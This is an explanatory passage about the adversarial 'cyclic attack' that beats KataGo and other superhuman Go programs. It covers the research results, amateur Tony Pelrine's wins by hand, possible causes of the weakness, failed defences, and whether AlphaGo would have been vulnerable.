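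The adversarial policy started as a random network that would have lost every game against a strong opponent. The researchers therefore trained it first against a weak, early version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Once it reached the strongest version, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits a move. The training used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

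An earlier adversarial policy got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules for computer play. Many people would have considered KataGo the winner of those games. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the trick failed in all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got the cyclic attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones and loses it.

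The cyclic attack also works against KataGo without the patch. The adversarial policy won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, 82% of 50 games at one million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With only 50 games, the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. But a search of that size takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. They also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move every time.

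The adversarial policy is nevertheless a very weak Go player. Tony Wang, the lead author and a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. When the researchers let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server, it ended up at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The policy beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it can't simply be a stronger player than KataGo, because it loses to novices.

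### Pelrine's games

Pelrine had no computer help while he played. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that had no connection with the researchers and was the strongest bot available there. According to *Human games*, the researchers' online record, he captured the ring even in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games are a small sample, but a player with a true win rate below about 68% would be unlikely to win 14 of them.

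He also beat the bot after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A top professional who received nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent. Shin Jinseo had to receive two stones to beat KataGo by ordinary play.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move, although the researchers give no win rate for that setting. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. His games were informal, like Fan Hui's two wins over AlphaGo, because none was part of an announced match.

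Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking, while the research paper calls him a Go expert. An amateur can be an expert, since the term only means a player without professional status. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives his grade as amateur 6 dan, based on an American Go Association database, and compares it to an international master in chess.

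It is less clear how good a player has to be. Vice wrote that even intermediate players could exploit the weakness, but according to the forum post, its readers probably can't. The attacker has to surround a very large group and still hold enough of the rest of the board, which is beyond most casual players. But Pelrine could win even after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap, so somewhat weaker players could probably win an even game.

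Wang and colleagues report that other people have also independently used the cyclic attack by hand against KataGo, and against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. They give no names or scores for these players, so it is unclear how many there are or how often they won.

### How the cyclic attack works

Pelrine's win as White against KataGo at 100,000 visits shows the steps.

1. **Build an inner group.** By move 36 he had a small group of stones in the upper right part of the board.
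2. **Lure KataGo into surrounding it.** By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was the one that closed its stones into a ring around the inner group.
3. **Surround the ring.** By move 122 White's stones enclosed the ring from the outside as well.
4. **Capture the ring.** Pelrine then had to make the capture certain before KataGo defended. By move 210 none of KataGo's stones in that area could escape, and it resigned.

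The ring is caught between the stones inside it and those outside. KataGo can usually save it by capturing the inner group, which has few liberties, or by breaking out. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur would find the right defence practically every time. KataGo often doesn't look for it, because its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. In many games the estimate collapses only one move before the capture.

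David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested an explanation. A network of KataGo's type passes information across the board from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer. To judge whether a group is safe, it has to combine what it finds along the whole group, including the liberties. In an ordinary group, which branches without closing on itself, this works well. In a ring the information can travel all the way round and arrive again, and the network can't tell that it has already counted it. A ring with five liberties might then look as safe as a group with ten or fifteen. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

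A reader in the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved* doubted that Wu's explanation was complete, because KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, since KataGo handles such problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports him on that point. They took a position from one of Pelrine's games and broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. The change left every group's liberties and the best next moves the same, and altered the score by at most one point, yet the evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically. The ring itself therefore seems to cause the error.

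It is less certain that double counting is the cause, especially because KataGo's network already receives some liberty counts as input. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He also mentions a possible cause involving eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. A rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones works for nearly all groups but can fail for a ring. Rings are so rare in normal games that the network has had little chance to learn the exception.

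### Attempts to fix KataGo

In mid-December 2022 Wu began to train KataGo on the problem. He hand-picked positions with rings and had about 0.08% of its self-play games start from them. By May 2023 the original adversarial policy won none of 400 games against the new KataGo when KataGo used search. The researchers then trained the policy further against the improved networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

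Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine and several others from the first project, repeated the test on later versions. The table shows how often the adversarial policies beat each version. The 2022 policy is the original, and the researchers trained a new or improved one for each later version.

| KataGo version | Visits a move | Games won by the adversarial policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
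| June 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rise after May 2023 shows that well over a year of extra training had not removed KataGo's weakness. It does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because the researchers had trained the adversarial policies in different ways and for different lengths of time. KataGo did become harder to attack, since no policy came close to the original 97.3% at 4,096 visits.

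The team also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It then needs to take one stone back, but can't, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. As a result, one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which Pelrine beat KataGo with the gift attack by hand, so a human could still beat KataGo after it was retrained.

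Two more ambitious defences did not solve the problem either. In one, the team trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, the copy learned to resist the latest adversarial policy, and the policy then learned to beat it again. The copy became good at stopping attacks it had already faced, but the last adversarial policy still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

The other defence tested whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points. The team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. With twice as many visits, it lost 78% of its games to an adversarial policy that used rings. Tseng and colleagues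 now suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that punishes this mistake.

KataGo has become stronger since those tests. The KataGo training site announced new networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has released transformer-based networks. Neither announcement mentions rings, and the vision transformer's results give little reason to expect the new design alone to help with them. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings differ in size, liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups, and no set of training examples can cover every combination.

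Nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversarial policy against the 2026 networks. Pelrine's original attack may well fail against them, but researchers found a new variation of it for every earlier version they tested, so it would be surprising if the latest ones were immune.

### Whether AlphaGo had the same weakness

Nobody tried the cyclic attack on AlphaGo, which DeepMind had retired more than five years before Pelrine's wins became news. The best evidence that it would have worked is that several other programs share the weakness. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero came from different developers but learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. People also beat FineArt with the cyclic attack, although it is not publicly available to download and inspect.

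*Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the work on defences, notes that AlphaGo and its successors relied on convolutional networks, the type in which the weakness was first found. Wu told Go Magic that the network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, had no part that could take in the whole board at once. He added such a part to KataGo, which still misjudged rings. If a narrow view of the board contributes to the error, DeepMind's programs were probably no safer than KataGo.

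Timbers and colleagues (2022) came closest to a direct test. They trained an adversarial policy against a replica of AlphaZero, using a method similar to the one used on KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. A program of DeepMind's own design could therefore lose regularly to an opponent trained to exploit it, though these results do not show that rings were the reason. The replica may not have been superhuman at 800 visits, since estimates of its strength range from the top 300 human players to slightly above the best.

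The main evidence that other programs were safer is that the adversarial policy trained against KataGo did poorly against them. It won only 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. But it had never trained against either program, and throughout each game it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Even a few wins against superhuman programs are remarkable for a player that loses to novices. Pelrine, who could adapt to his opponent, won six of his nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The policy's low win rates were therefore probably due more to its own limitations than to the other programs' safety.

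AlphaGo's design is a better reason to doubt that the strategy would have worked, at least against the versions that played Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Those versions had learned partly from human games and, unlike KataGo, combined their value network's estimates with quick playouts. Some playouts would have captured a doomed ring of stones, which might have offset the value network's error. But the playouts were crude, so their effect might have been too weak or come too late.

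AlphaGo Zero very likely had the weakness, given how closely Leela Zero follows its approach. AlphaGo Lee more likely than not had it too, but the evidence is weaker. Its mistake in the fourth game at Seoul, a wrong answer to a wedge, doesn't settle whether it had the weakness.

Lee could hardly have used the cyclic attack in 2016. The researchers discovered it through about a million games against a program they could run as often as they liked, and no Go program as strong as AlphaGo was freely available at the time.
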